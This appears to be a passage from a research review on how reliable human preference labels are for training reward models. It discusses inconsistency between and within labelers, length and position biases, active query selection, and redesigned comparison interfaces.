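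The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% in cases they had discussed with each other. Discussion may have corrected some errors, for example if one researcher pointed out an invented detail in a summary that the other had missed. But one researcher may also have given way on a matter of taste, or the two may have adopted a rule about how much a summary can leave out. Agreement would then rise even though neither original label was a mistake. One test would be to tell a newcomer the facts raised in the discussion but not the label the researchers settled on. If the newcomer usually chose the same label, the discussion had probably corrected oversights. Without such a test, the 95% is only weak evidence that careful thought corrects labeling errors.

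Most labeling errors in this project seem to have been independent. Single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority label from three people matched them 77% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would predict 78% for the majority if every pair had the same gap in quality and everyone judged independently. If most labelers had shared a shortcut that the researchers did not, taking the majority would have raised agreement by less than it did.

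Labelers also rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but keeping them was still better than dropping them. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. We would expect this if the extra errors were random, since even a label with a 40% lapse rate carries some information. The results are weaker evidence about directional shortcuts, because if labelers favoured longer summaries in both the training data and the reward model's test data, a model that learned to favour length would look accurate.

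Meta saw a similar pattern in 2023, when it trained its chatbot Llama 2-Chat on more than a million comparisons. Labelers chose the better of two answers and graded how much better it was. Meta measured how often its reward models for helpfulness and safety predicted labels they had not been trained on.

| Labeler's grade | Helpfulness model correct | Safety model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
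| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All labels | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Labelers also agreed with each other more often when the answers were more distinct. The accuracy in the "negligibly better" row is close to 50%, which could happen even if the labels were careful. At a gap of 0.2, a reward model that gave the exact gap would predict only 55% of careful labels.

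The grades also came from the labelers themselves, so they aren't an independent measure of closeness. Someone who skimmed two very different answers and saw no difference might also have clicked "negligibly better". Meta's figures can't separate the effect of closeness from that of effort, or rule out differing values. Mistakes matter most on the more distinct pairs, where Meta also considered accuracy most important.

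### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can rule out differences between people by asking the same person the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT. The model that wrote the answers had access to personal details about the user for only one of the two. Three days later, ten of these people repeated 75 judgments without seeing their earlier choices.

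| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The sample is too small to establish that slight preferences are less stable. The difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points, and the true margin is probably wider because all the judgments came from ten people.

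The scoring also favours strong preferences. Choosing "about the same" the second time did not count as preferring the same answer again. On the five-point scale, that choice was one step from a first rating of "slightly better" but two steps from "much better".

Closeness between the answers, ambivalence and carelessness could each explain these changes, but differences in values between people can't. Nearly identical answers were probably rare, because an AI model had chosen pairs whose answers differed substantially. Many of the slight preferences may therefore have reflected trade-offs between answers with different strengths.

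Because consistency was low, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 "much better" pairs. The finding by Stiennon and colleagues suggests that excluding the other pairs may have discarded useful labels.

### Inconsistent scores, even for a greeting

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether many labels reflect a preference at all. They sort labels into four types and recommend treating each type differently.

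| Type | Where the label comes from | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The labeler has no opinion but answers anyway | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The labeler forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The labeler misread the output or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen labelers |
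| Genuine preference | The labeler has a real view, though it may not be fully settled | Use it for training and allow for differences between people |

They propose four consistency tests to tell these types apart: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the outputs, and asking about several items that involve the same value. They ran the first two on existing data.

The repetition test used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical items. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points, and in 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. The researchers classified these 44 by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference.

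One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Judging a greeting takes almost no work, so people are clearly inconsistent on easy questions too. Of the 44 cases, 18 involved greetings, thanks or similar small talk, another 18 involved opinions, values or tasks such as creative writing, and the remaining eight were factual. These counts can't show which kind of content people score least consistently, because small talk is more likely to recur word for word.

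The classification depends partly on the researchers' assumptions. They looked for a plausible preference behind each pair of scores and leaned towards calling the case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of one, so it is not surprising that they put all 18 cases of small talk in that category. Someone accidentally choosing the wrong point on the scale would have looked the same as a non-attitude.

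For the rewording test, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which people rate the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They compared seven pairs of similar requests that 100 people had rated. In three pairs, the two requests meant the same thing, and 16.7% of the time a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. In the other four pairs, one request was more harmful, and 7.9% of the time people rated it at least about 15 points below the milder one.

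The less consistent half of the labelers gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labelers, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the remaining labels were more accurate, because the study had no independent standard of harm. The limits of the scale may also explain part of the effect. Someone who rates almost everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so people who see more harm will tend to look more reliable. The researchers leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent labelers would improve a reward model.

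They also consider whether people were not paying attention. They reply that people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items still gave inconsistent answers elsewhere. This is a good argument against blaming a few people who ignored the whole task, but a weaker one against satisficing, since a labeler who takes shortcuts only on hard queries would also pass the checks and do well on clear items.

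Both tests rule out differing values between people as an explanation, but they don't separate effort from ambiguity. They also use scores for single items instead of comparisons, and a person who scores more generously one day than another might still prefer the same answer on both days.

### When people defend a choice they did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether labelers remember what they chose. Fifty people picked the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to Venus, but after the swap praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

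Psychologists call this choice blindness and had previously found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions. It doesn't show that the original choices were careless, because people may read two texts properly and then forget which one they preferred, especially since the page showed only one of them. But it does mean that a sensible written reason is poor evidence that the labeler weighed the two answers. The result also doesn't show whether effort, closeness or ambiguity was the cause.

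Wu argues that close pairs are the most vulnerable, but the evidence comes from AI judges, which were more likely to accept a false report of their own choice when their first preference was weak.

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing some of the labels in a public dataset. The smaller of two reward models flipped its preference on 40% of pairs when the reversed labels came from the closest 30% of pairs, compared with 23% when they came from the clearest 30%.

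This seems to contradict the earlier calculation that errors on near-ties do little harm, but Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. Guessing on 30% of pairs would mislabel only about 15%, and those errors would partly cancel out. Reversal is more like an extreme directional shortcut. Counting flips also gives every pair the same weight, regardless of its value gap.

When Wu reversed a random 10% of labels in the same experiment, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer trying to detect bad labels could easily overlook. When Wu reversed a random half of the labels, leaving nothing to learn from them, the correlation between the reward model's scores and the length of the answers rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model can therefore favour long answers even when its labels don't, so a length bias in the model doesn't prove that labelers used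 length as a shortcut.

### Human and synthetic labels for a simulated robot

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared human labels with a known standard. People watched pairs of videos of a simulated two-legged walker and chose the better example of standing, walking or running. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. Some walkers learned from these labels. Others learned from synthetic labels, which a program computed from the task's hand-written reward formula, so they were always correct by that standard.

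The study used active query selection, choosing pairs by how much its reward models disagreed about them. It did not compare this with choosing pairs at random, but it shows how people handle such queries. In this table, a score of 1 means that a walker did as well as one trained directly on the formula.

| Task | After one round: human labels | After one round: synthetic labels | After the last round: human labels | After the last round: synthetic labels |
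|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human labels worked better at the start, when the walker moved mostly at random, and worse at the end, when its movements were close to the target. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the comparisons had become harder for people. Yet they also interpret a rise in agreement between labelers over that period as a sign that choosing had become easier. Agreement rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 on kappa, a measure corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

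Random guessing is a poor explanation for the worse results at the end. It would have lowered agreement, and taking the majority of 50 people would have removed most of its effect. Labelers may instead have shared a standard that differed from the formula. The human-trained walker was supposed to walk but ended up running, with both feet off the ground at once. A shared visual shortcut would also fit the results. The human-trained and synthetic-trained walkers also produced different videos after the first round, so the later human and synthetic labels are for different pairs.

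Mismatches between human labels and the formula's labels did not always do harm. For running, the human labels matched the formula's on only 58% of the first-round pairs, yet training on the human labels produced a slightly better walker. Metcalf and colleagues suggest this is because people could call a tie, while the formula always picked a winner.

They also tried training only on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement between labelers. This gave worse results than training on a random 100 for standing (0.55 instead of 0.66) and walking (0.56 instead of 0.87), and made little difference for running. As with the low-confidence labels for the Reddit summaries, dropping the contested pairs seems to have removed useful information.

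### Time, length and position

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an easy and a hard set of comparisons. For the easy set, six AI models of very different ability answered each question. For the hard set, one capable model wrote all six answers. Twenty people with graduate-level education compared answers to 50 questions. Different people judged each pair in its two orders, and their verdicts conflicted 14.5% of the time on the easy set and 33.2% on the hard set.

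People spent an average of 7.3 minutes on each easy comparison and 10.4 minutes on each hard one, which suggests that they didn't react to difficulty by giving up early. Shubatt and Yang saw the same pattern with phone plans.

However, the hard answers may also have been longer, since two of the models in the easy set were very small. A few people could also have hurried without it showing in the average. Nobody judged the same pair in both orders, so the conflicting verdicts reflect both the effect of position and ordinary disagreement. The study is good evidence that people agree less when the answers are close, but it doesn't isolate the effect of effort or of differing values.

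*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) includes a small study in which six people compared AI answers to coding questions, judging them from the point of view of a described user, such as a beginner. In interviews afterward, several said they had sometimes skimmed especially long answers and relied on rules of thumb. Pairs of labelers agreed 94% of the time on standard prompts but only 40% of the time on longer prompts that included the user's wishes.

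The paper calls the second figure inconclusive, because few of the pairs had such prompts. Closeness is probably not the whole explanation, since the AI judges agreed on the winner in all of them. But those pairs had both longer answers and unfamiliar preferences to judge by, so the study can't show which mattered. Labelers could also call a tie, which gave them another way to disagree.

The best evidence on length comes from a study of lawyers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write legal documents at three levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers compared them in pairs. The lawyers picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. They took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, although the instructions allowed up to 20. The median is low partly because each lawyer compared the same three documents with each other and had already read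 some of them.

The better documents tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues therefore had some of the lawyers judge 300 more pairs, using a new version of the worse document to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. If that share applies to the 66.9% accuracy, the lawyers would choose the better document about 56% of the time without help from length.

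The estimate assumes that extra length helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the worse document changed nothing else that mattered. Length may be part of quality in legal work, where a careful answer covers more exceptions. Yang and colleagues therefore don't call the whole effect a bias, though they suggest relying on length may be one reason the comparisons were so quick. The study has an outside standard of quality, which most of the other studies lack, but it doesn't show whether lawyers relied on length more on harder comparisons.

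In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual study, people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and AI judges did so in 64.9%. The two rates were almost the same when the answers were similar in length, but when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, AI judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. These figures don't measure how often the longer answer was better.

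Answer order seems to matter less. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that labelers preferred the second answer more often than the first, by 5.1 percentage points, but stronger models may have written more of the second answers. For *PARIKSHA* (2024), researchers repeated 10% of the comparisons with the order reversed, and the human choices were more than 90% consistent on average. Neither result is broken down by difficulty, so the averages could hide a larger effect on hard pairs.

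None of these studies changes how much work a comparison takes while keeping the value gap the same. Researchers could do this by planting a false step in one of two proofs, then making a longer version of the pair by adding correct routine steps to both. If labellers are told to prefer correct proofs, the gap is the same in both versions, so the extra work would be the likely cause of any drop in correct choices. With random assignment and independent labels, about 200 labels per version would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% correct to 80%. Making the flawed proof the longer one in half of the pairs would also show whether the extra errors were random or came from a preference for longer proofs.

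## Does choosing informative comparisons pay off when people answer them?

*Query Learning Can Work Poorly When a Human Oracle Is Used* (Lang and Baum, 1992) reported this problem long before chatbots. A neural network learning to recognise handwritten digits generated its own images for people to label. In theory, the most useful images lie on the boundary between two digits, where the network can't predict the answer. But people labelled such images unreliably, and many of the images were blends that didn't look like any digit.

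Choosing from existing outputs avoids the worst of this problem, since two chatbot answers are at least readable, but a pair that lies on a boundary is still hard to judge.

Blum, Chalasani and colleagues formalized the problem in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries* (1995). In their model, questions near the boundary may get wrong answers or "don't know", while all other answers are correct. The learner is never tested on cases from the unreliable region near the boundary. They proved that some kinds of rule can still be learned under these conditions.

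A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a thermostat learns the temperature above which someone calls a room warm by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds. The true threshold is 21 degrees, but the person's answers are unreliable between 20.5 and 21.5. If the person wrongly calls 21.25 degrees "not warm", the search moves higher. But every answer above 21.5 is correct, so the estimate can't be more than half a degree out. If no room is ever between 20.5 and 21.5 degrees, the error has no consequences.

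This is a reasonable description of two goldfish poems of nearly equal quality. The reward model may rank them wrongly, but the error matters little. The description doesn't fit the two ten-page proofs, because their value gap is large and the false step is hard to find. The developer also needs the reward model to rank such pairs correctly. So the theory supports asking about close pairs, but not about pairs that are hard to check.

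### Tests with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain, their preferred rule for selecting questions, with volume removal. Fifteen people judged simulated cars and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 judged the movements of a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each question.

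People rated the information gain questions as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several questions whose options people couldn't tell apart. In the two simulated tasks, people then compared the behaviour each rule led to and preferred the behaviour from information gain.

This is good evidence against questions with nearly identical options. It is weaker evidence that informative questions help in general, because nobody in the study answered randomly chosen ones. The researchers compared information gain with random choice only in simulations, where information gain led to slightly fewer wrong answers. But the simulated users followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so their errors depended only on the gap in value between the options. Each person in the study also began by ranking the features that mattered, such as speed, to make their answers more consistent. People who label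 chatbot answers may have no such ranking in mind.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) directly compares choosing informative comparisons with choosing them at random. Its method shows people short recordings of past behaviour, learns a reward from their choices, and then trains a new behaviour without further trial and error. In one task, a ball has to reach a particular place in a maze. The researchers know the true reward, so they can score the result.

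Six people each labeled 100 randomly drawn pairs of recordings. The researchers trained one reward model on 15 of these pairs chosen at random and another on 15 about which an ensemble of reward models disagreed. They then repeated the comparison with all 600 labels pooled. The table shows the results on the same scale as an earlier experiment, in which a program computed the labels from the true reward. On this scale, 0 is the performance of a ball moving at random and 100 is that of a ball trained on the true reward.

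| Source of the labels | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| One person (average of six) | 83.5 | 81.2 |
| Six people, pooled | 86.5 | 86.6 |

Active selection gained almost 15 points with computed labels and nothing with human ones. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the small pool used with human labels. With computed labels, the algorithm could search pairs from a very large set of recordings, but with human labels it had only 100 to choose from. The tie on the pooled data is consistent with their explanation. Worse human answers on the selected pairs could also produce this result, but the small pool is a simpler explanation.

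Chance could also explain the small loss on individual data. Random choice did better for four of the six people, disagreement did clearly better for one, and the last was a tie. A paired test on the six differences gives a p-value of about 0.16. (The average that Shin and colleagues print for disagreement, 117.25 on the original scale, doesn't match their six individual scores, which average 117.75. The table uses the individual scores.)

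The experiment used 100-pair pools because retraining an ensemble between questions would have kept people waiting. As a result, nobody sat through a session made up only of informative questions, so the experiment couldn't have detected whether such a session tires or frustrates people. But since the true reward is known, researchers could still use the data to count how many labels were wrong among the pairs chosen by disagreement and among the random ones.

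Active selection can also do worse than random choice for reasons unrelated to the people answering. Shin and colleagues estimated uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single reward model. Choosing pairs by disagreement between these reduced versions was worse than random choice for all six people. It was also worse with computed labels, 52.6 against 71.6, so the likely cause is a poor estimate of uncertainty.

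*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and includes labels from a larger crowd. On computed labels for 12 robot and maze tasks, choosing questions by information gain helped three of the five methods by amounts that chance would rarely produce, and the ensemble gained most. The researchers' own method improved only slightly, possibly by chance, and dropout did not benefit.

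Zhou and Biyik then repeated the test with crowdsourced human labels. None of the five methods did better with active selection than with random choice, not even the ensemble. The researchers suspect that the labelers had different preferences, which the reward models could not represent.

Suppose half the crowd prefers a walking robot to be fast and the other half prefers it to be steady. A pair that sets speed against steadiness will then split the crowd evenly, even if everyone answers carefully. The algorithm may keep choosing such pairs, although the crowd has no single preference for it to learn. Shortcuts on those pairs would produce a similar split. To tell real disagreement from shortcuts, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions again.

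The comparison is also limited because no method predicted the crowd's labels well, with or without active selection. If a reward model can't learn much from any set of labels, the choice of questions will make little difference.

So the evidence from people is limited. Active selection showed no clear advantage over random choice in either of these two comparisons, but neither shows that people's errors caused this.

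### Why simulated labelers cannot settle the question

Most evaluations of active selection involve no people. Instead, a program adds up the true reward over each of two recordings and labels the one with the higher total as better. This lets researchers repeat an experiment dozens of times cheaply, but it can't show whether people make more mistakes on informative comparisons, because the program labels long, confusing recordings as accurately as short ones.

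Some researchers add errors to simulated labels. In their main experiments, Zhou and Biyik drew each label from the Bradley–Terry formula, with settings that made about 5–15% of labels wrong. Their selection rule uses the same formula to predict how reliably the labeler will answer, so such a test can show that the rule works when its assumptions about people are true, but not whether they are true.

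B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee, Smith and colleagues introduced in 2021, offers a wider range of imperfect labelers. It can combine the following behaviours.

| Simulated labeler | What the program does | What the behaviour depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula | The value gap |
| Mistaken | Reverses the correct label at a fixed rate, such as 10% | Nothing about the pair |
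| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each recording | When the good and bad moments occur |
| Skipping | Gives no label if both recordings are poor | The quality of the better recording |
| Tying | Calls a tie if the totals are close | The value gap |

Two of the five, noise and ties, depend on how close the options are, but none depends on how much work or knowledge a comparison requires. Reversing 10% of labels has the same effect as answering 20% of comparisons at random (a 20% lapse rate), since half of random answers are correct. However, that rate is the same for every pair, and the case against informative queries depends on lapse rates that differ between pairs.

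The short-sighted labeler comes closest to a directional shortcut. If each step back in time reduces the weight by 10%, the second half of a 50-step recording counts about 14 times as much as the first half. The labeler will therefore prefer a robot that stumbles early and finishes well to one that does the opposite, much as a person might judge a long answer by its last paragraph. But this labeler is equally short-sighted about every pair, so a better test of satisficing would make it more short-sighted, or more often mistaken, as the recordings get longer. That test would measure how much a given link between difficulty and error harms the results, though measuring the strength of the link would require data from people.

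Researchers still use B-Pref's errors to stand in for human imperfection. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots for up to 100 scripted users who each wanted a different style of movement, such as a certain speed. The study didn't test ways of choosing queries, but it shows that the effect of such errors can be mild. In one task, the average satisfaction of 100 users, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 with perfect labels and 0.52 with B-Pref errors. In another task, it fell from 0.42 to 0.35.

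Part of the reason is that Kim and Choi trained each reward model until it predicted at least 90% of a set of perfect labels correctly, so errors that would have kept a model below that level never reached the next stage. A developer who has only human labels can't apply this check.

The tasks can also hide the effect of bad labels. Shin and colleagues tested 17 standard tasks by replacing the true reward with zero or another constant. This removed at least 20% of the benefit of training in only five tasks. In one running task, the simulated animal scored 4,096 with the true reward and 3,984 with a constant one. The recordings already showed decent running, and the training algorithm stayed close to the recorded behavior. A selection method can look successful on such a task even if its reward model has learned nothing.

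With computed labels, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement beat random choice on 14 of the 16 tasks for which Shin and colleagues report both. Most of those wins were on tasks where the reward hardly mattered. Of the five tasks where it did matter, disagreement won four, some by wide margins, and lost a traffic simulation, where it scored 89 and random choice scored 110. Each score is an average of only three runs, so single results are uncertain, but the overall pattern suggests that active selection can help when labels are correct.

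### Active selection with AI judges

Studies of language models usually use AI judges instead of people. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare active and random selection in direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. At each step, the language model wrote several answers to a batch of prompts, the selection method chose which pairs of answers the judge would label, and the model was updated using those labels.

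The active method first picked the prompts on which the language model was least certain what to write. It then picked the pairs of answers to those prompts that had the largest gap in implicit reward. An answer's implicit reward is a score based on how much more likely the model is to write that answer than it was before training.

The results below come from training models to be harmless. Each figure is the share of comparisons that the trained model won against its starting version, averaged over three runs.

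| Judge | Language model | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 (1.7B) | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Skywork reward model | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3 (1.7B) | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork reward model | Gemma (2B) | 73.6% | 72.7% |

Random selection did better in four of the five rows. It was also faster, with one round of selection and training taking 9 seconds, while active selection took 181, about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern language model already needs little steering and that its own answers vary enough that a random sample is enough to train it.

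Active selection looked better with two weaker judges, but win rates from those judges can be misleading. In one run, Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to empty text on all 16 test prompts, and the judge still preferred it to the starting version more than 70% of the time. Random selection led to collapses like this more often. With the same judge, it lowered Gemma's scores on general ability tests by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left them almost unchanged. However, the random runs varied widely, and the difference was much smaller for the other two models. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may sometimes make training more stable, but not more efficient.

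None of this tests whether people take shortcuts, because the judge was an AI. It doesn't get tired over a long session, although it can have biases of its own. The second stage of the selection also does the opposite of methods that favour uncertain comparisons, because it selects pairs that the language model already rates as lopsided. If the true value gaps were large as well, a person would probably have found many of these pairs easy. The study therefore gives a separate reason to doubt that active selection is worthwhile, which would apply even if people answered every query perfectly.

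### When leaving out difficult examples helps

If hard comparisons get bad labels, leaving them out should improve training. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a large improvement from doing this in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, but they attribute it to the limits of the language model rather than to bad labels.

To measure difficulty, they split a set of labeled pairs in half and trained a language model on each half. Each model then predicted the labels in the half it hadn't seen, and they scored each prediction with the penalty used to fit a reward model. After repeating this with three different splits, they ranked the pairs by their average penalty and trained a new model on the easiest half.

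Gao and colleagues report gains of 9 to 16 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. One model's win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9%, and another's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Part of the improvement came from longer answers, which they acknowledge their method tends to produce. When the test corrected for length, the gains were 12 and 6.7 points, which is still a lot for a method that discards half the data.

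Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels were responsible by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. This did not help. If most of those labels had been wrong, reversing them should have improved the data.

However, the test can only rule out that more than half of the group's labels were wrong. If exactly half were wrong, reversing them all would still leave half wrong, so as many as 20% of the labels in the whole dataset could be errors without the reversal helping. Gao and colleagues also ran this test only on the cleaner of their two datasets. The hardest pairs did more damage in the other one, UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabeled pairs.

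A second test fits their explanation better. They used a separate reward model to find labels in UltraFeedback that looked wrong, and reversed only those. The two win rates rose by 0.6 and 0.4 points, compared with 16.4 and 9.8 when they dropped the harder half. The reward model may have missed some errors, particularly if it shared the biases of the original labels, but wrong labels could explain such a difference only if it missed nearly all the harmful ones.

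They also varied the size of the language model. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the largest, with 14 billion, did best with the easiest 81%. This suggests that some pairs involve distinctions too fine for a small model to learn. Label errors alone would not obviously produce this pattern, since the labels were the same for all the models, but they might if larger models cope better with errors.

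UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, so this study isn't evidence about people either. But it offers an alternative explanation for any experiment in which hard comparisons make poor training data. Even perfect labels for those pairs might not have helped, so a developer who paid experts to label them carefully could see no benefit.

A study of another selection method seems to show the opposite. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (August 2025), Qi, Xu and Jin kept the pairs with the smallest gaps in implicit reward, which they regard as the most challenging. Training on 10% of the data, chosen this way, gave better results than training on data chosen by five other methods.

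The two findings may be compatible, because a pair can be hard for a model in two ways. The model may score the two answers equally, which gives the recorded label a probability of 50% and a penalty of 0.69. Or it may score the rejected answer higher, which gives a larger penalty, such as 1.61 when the recorded label has a probability of 20%. The pairs at the top of Gao and colleagues' ranking are therefore those whose labels contradict the model's scores, and near-ties rank lower. Training could help on near-ties but do harm on contradictions. The findings still conflict to the extent that Qi and colleagues' method also selects pairs on which the model scores the rejected answer higher.

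The distinction also limits what developers can do before they collect labels. They can spot near-ties in advance, because a reward model can score two answers that nobody has compared, but they can detect a contradiction only after someone has labeled the pair. Gao and colleagues' method can therefore clean a dataset, but it can't choose which questions to ask people.

### Sending the uncertain pairs to people

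Some developers now let an AI judge label most pairs and ask people about the rest. In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues use a reward model's scores to find pairs the AI judge has probably mislabeled, and send those to people for correction. They report matching the quality of full human labeling with 6–7% of the human work.

This method sends people the pairs that are hard for the AI judge and treats their answers as corrections. It works well when people can easily see what the judge missed, such as a joke that falls flat. When a pair is hard for people too, the method replaces one doubtful label with another and treats the new one as more reliable. Comparing the results with full human labeling won't reveal a shortcut that people take in both cases.

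Still, people in a pipeline of this kind only have to be more accurate than the AI judge on the hard pairs, even if they are less accurate on those than on easy ones. Suppose the accuracies are as follows.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge correct | 93% | 60% |
| People correct | 95% | 70% |
| Gain from asking people | 2 points | 10 points |

In this example, people answer the hard pairs much less accurately than the easy ones, yet each human label is worth five times as much on the hard pairs. If shortcuts pushed people's accuracy on hard pairs below 60%, asking them about those pairs would do harm. When AI labels aren't an option, hard pairs are still the better choice if a human label on one improves the reward model more than a label on an easier pair, even if it is less often correct.

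Developers can measure this. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two and used the results to predict which pairs were worth sending to people. The best mixtures beat both human labels alone and AI labels alone. Human labels were especially useful for prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns, but not for the most extreme ones. This could be because people take shortcuts on the hardest prompts, or because people and AI judges do equally well or equally badly on the extreme ones.

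## Which changes to the question make hard comparisons easier to answer well?

When developers need people to judge hard pairs, they can still change how they ask, instead of showing two long answers side by side and asking "Which is better?" Researchers have tested few of the alternatives on AI outputs, and nearly all of them lose some information.

### Giving people less to compare

The best evidence comes from health economics. In *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) asked 3,320 Dutch adults to make 21 choices, each between two imaginary states of health. Each state had five attributes, such as mobility and pain, with five levels of severity. Jonker and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the survey. In three versions, the two states had the same level on three attributes, so people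 only had to compare the other two. Some versions used colour, either to mark worse levels in darker purple or to highlight the attributes that differed.

| Attributes that differ | Colour | Choice consistency (first row = 1) | Dropped out during the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | None | 1 | 13.7% |
| Five | Shades of purple | 1.01 | 9.8% |
| Two | None | 1.33 | 9.6% |
| Two | Differences highlighted | 1.64 | 8.2% |
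| Two | Shades of purple | 1.67 | 7.3% |

Consistency here measures how reliably people choose, and it multiplies the value gap between the options. If people pick the better option 82% of the time in the plain version, a consistency of 1.33 raises that to 88%, and 1.67 raises it to 92%. Colour alone kept more people in the survey but didn't make their choices more consistent.

Holding attributes equal also blocks a shortcut, because someone who chooses by pain alone has to look at something else when both options involve the same pain. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-attendance*, estimated that people considered only two of the five attributes with neither equal attributes nor colour coding, three with one of these changes, and four with both.

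However, each simpler question covers less. By the same rule as for utility balance, a consistency of 1.33 multiplies the information from a balanced question by 1.78. The simpler questions are therefore more informative overall if simplifying them would lose less than 44% of the information at equal consistency. With purple shading, the limit is 64%. Jonker and colleagues suspect that fixing three of the five attributes was more than necessary.

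The redesign also changed what people seemed to want. When some attributes were held equal across the options, people put less weight on the first and last attributes in the list, and highlighting led them to put more weight on the most severe problems. Jonker and colleagues regard most of these shifts as improvements, but a developer can't assume that a clearer screen will reduce noise and leave the measured preferences unchanged.

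Something similar could work for text, although this proposal is untested. A language model would write one answer and then a second version with only one or two changes, which the labeler would see highlighted. The two ten-page proofs would be identical except for the step on page six, so the labeler would check one step instead of reading 20 pages. The versions would also be about the same length, so a preference for longer answers would not affect the choice.

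If two answers differ only in accuracy and nearly everyone prefers the more accurate one, their labels reveal little about how much warmth they would give up for accuracy. In the earlier example with two features, the trade-off pair was more than twice as informative as the pair that differed only in accuracy, so the simpler pair would become more informative only if reliability on the trade-off pair fell below 0.65. Changing two things, such as correcting an error and making the tone colder, would keep the trade-off and be closer to what Jonker and colleagues tested.

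Edited pairs may also lack the mistakes a language model makes on its own. But highlighting helps little with answers written separately, because nearly every sentence differs. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a screen for such answers. GPT-4 splits each answer into short claims, each containing one piece of information. The screen shows less relevant claims in lighter grey and draws links between similar claims in the two answers. The full answers remain visible.

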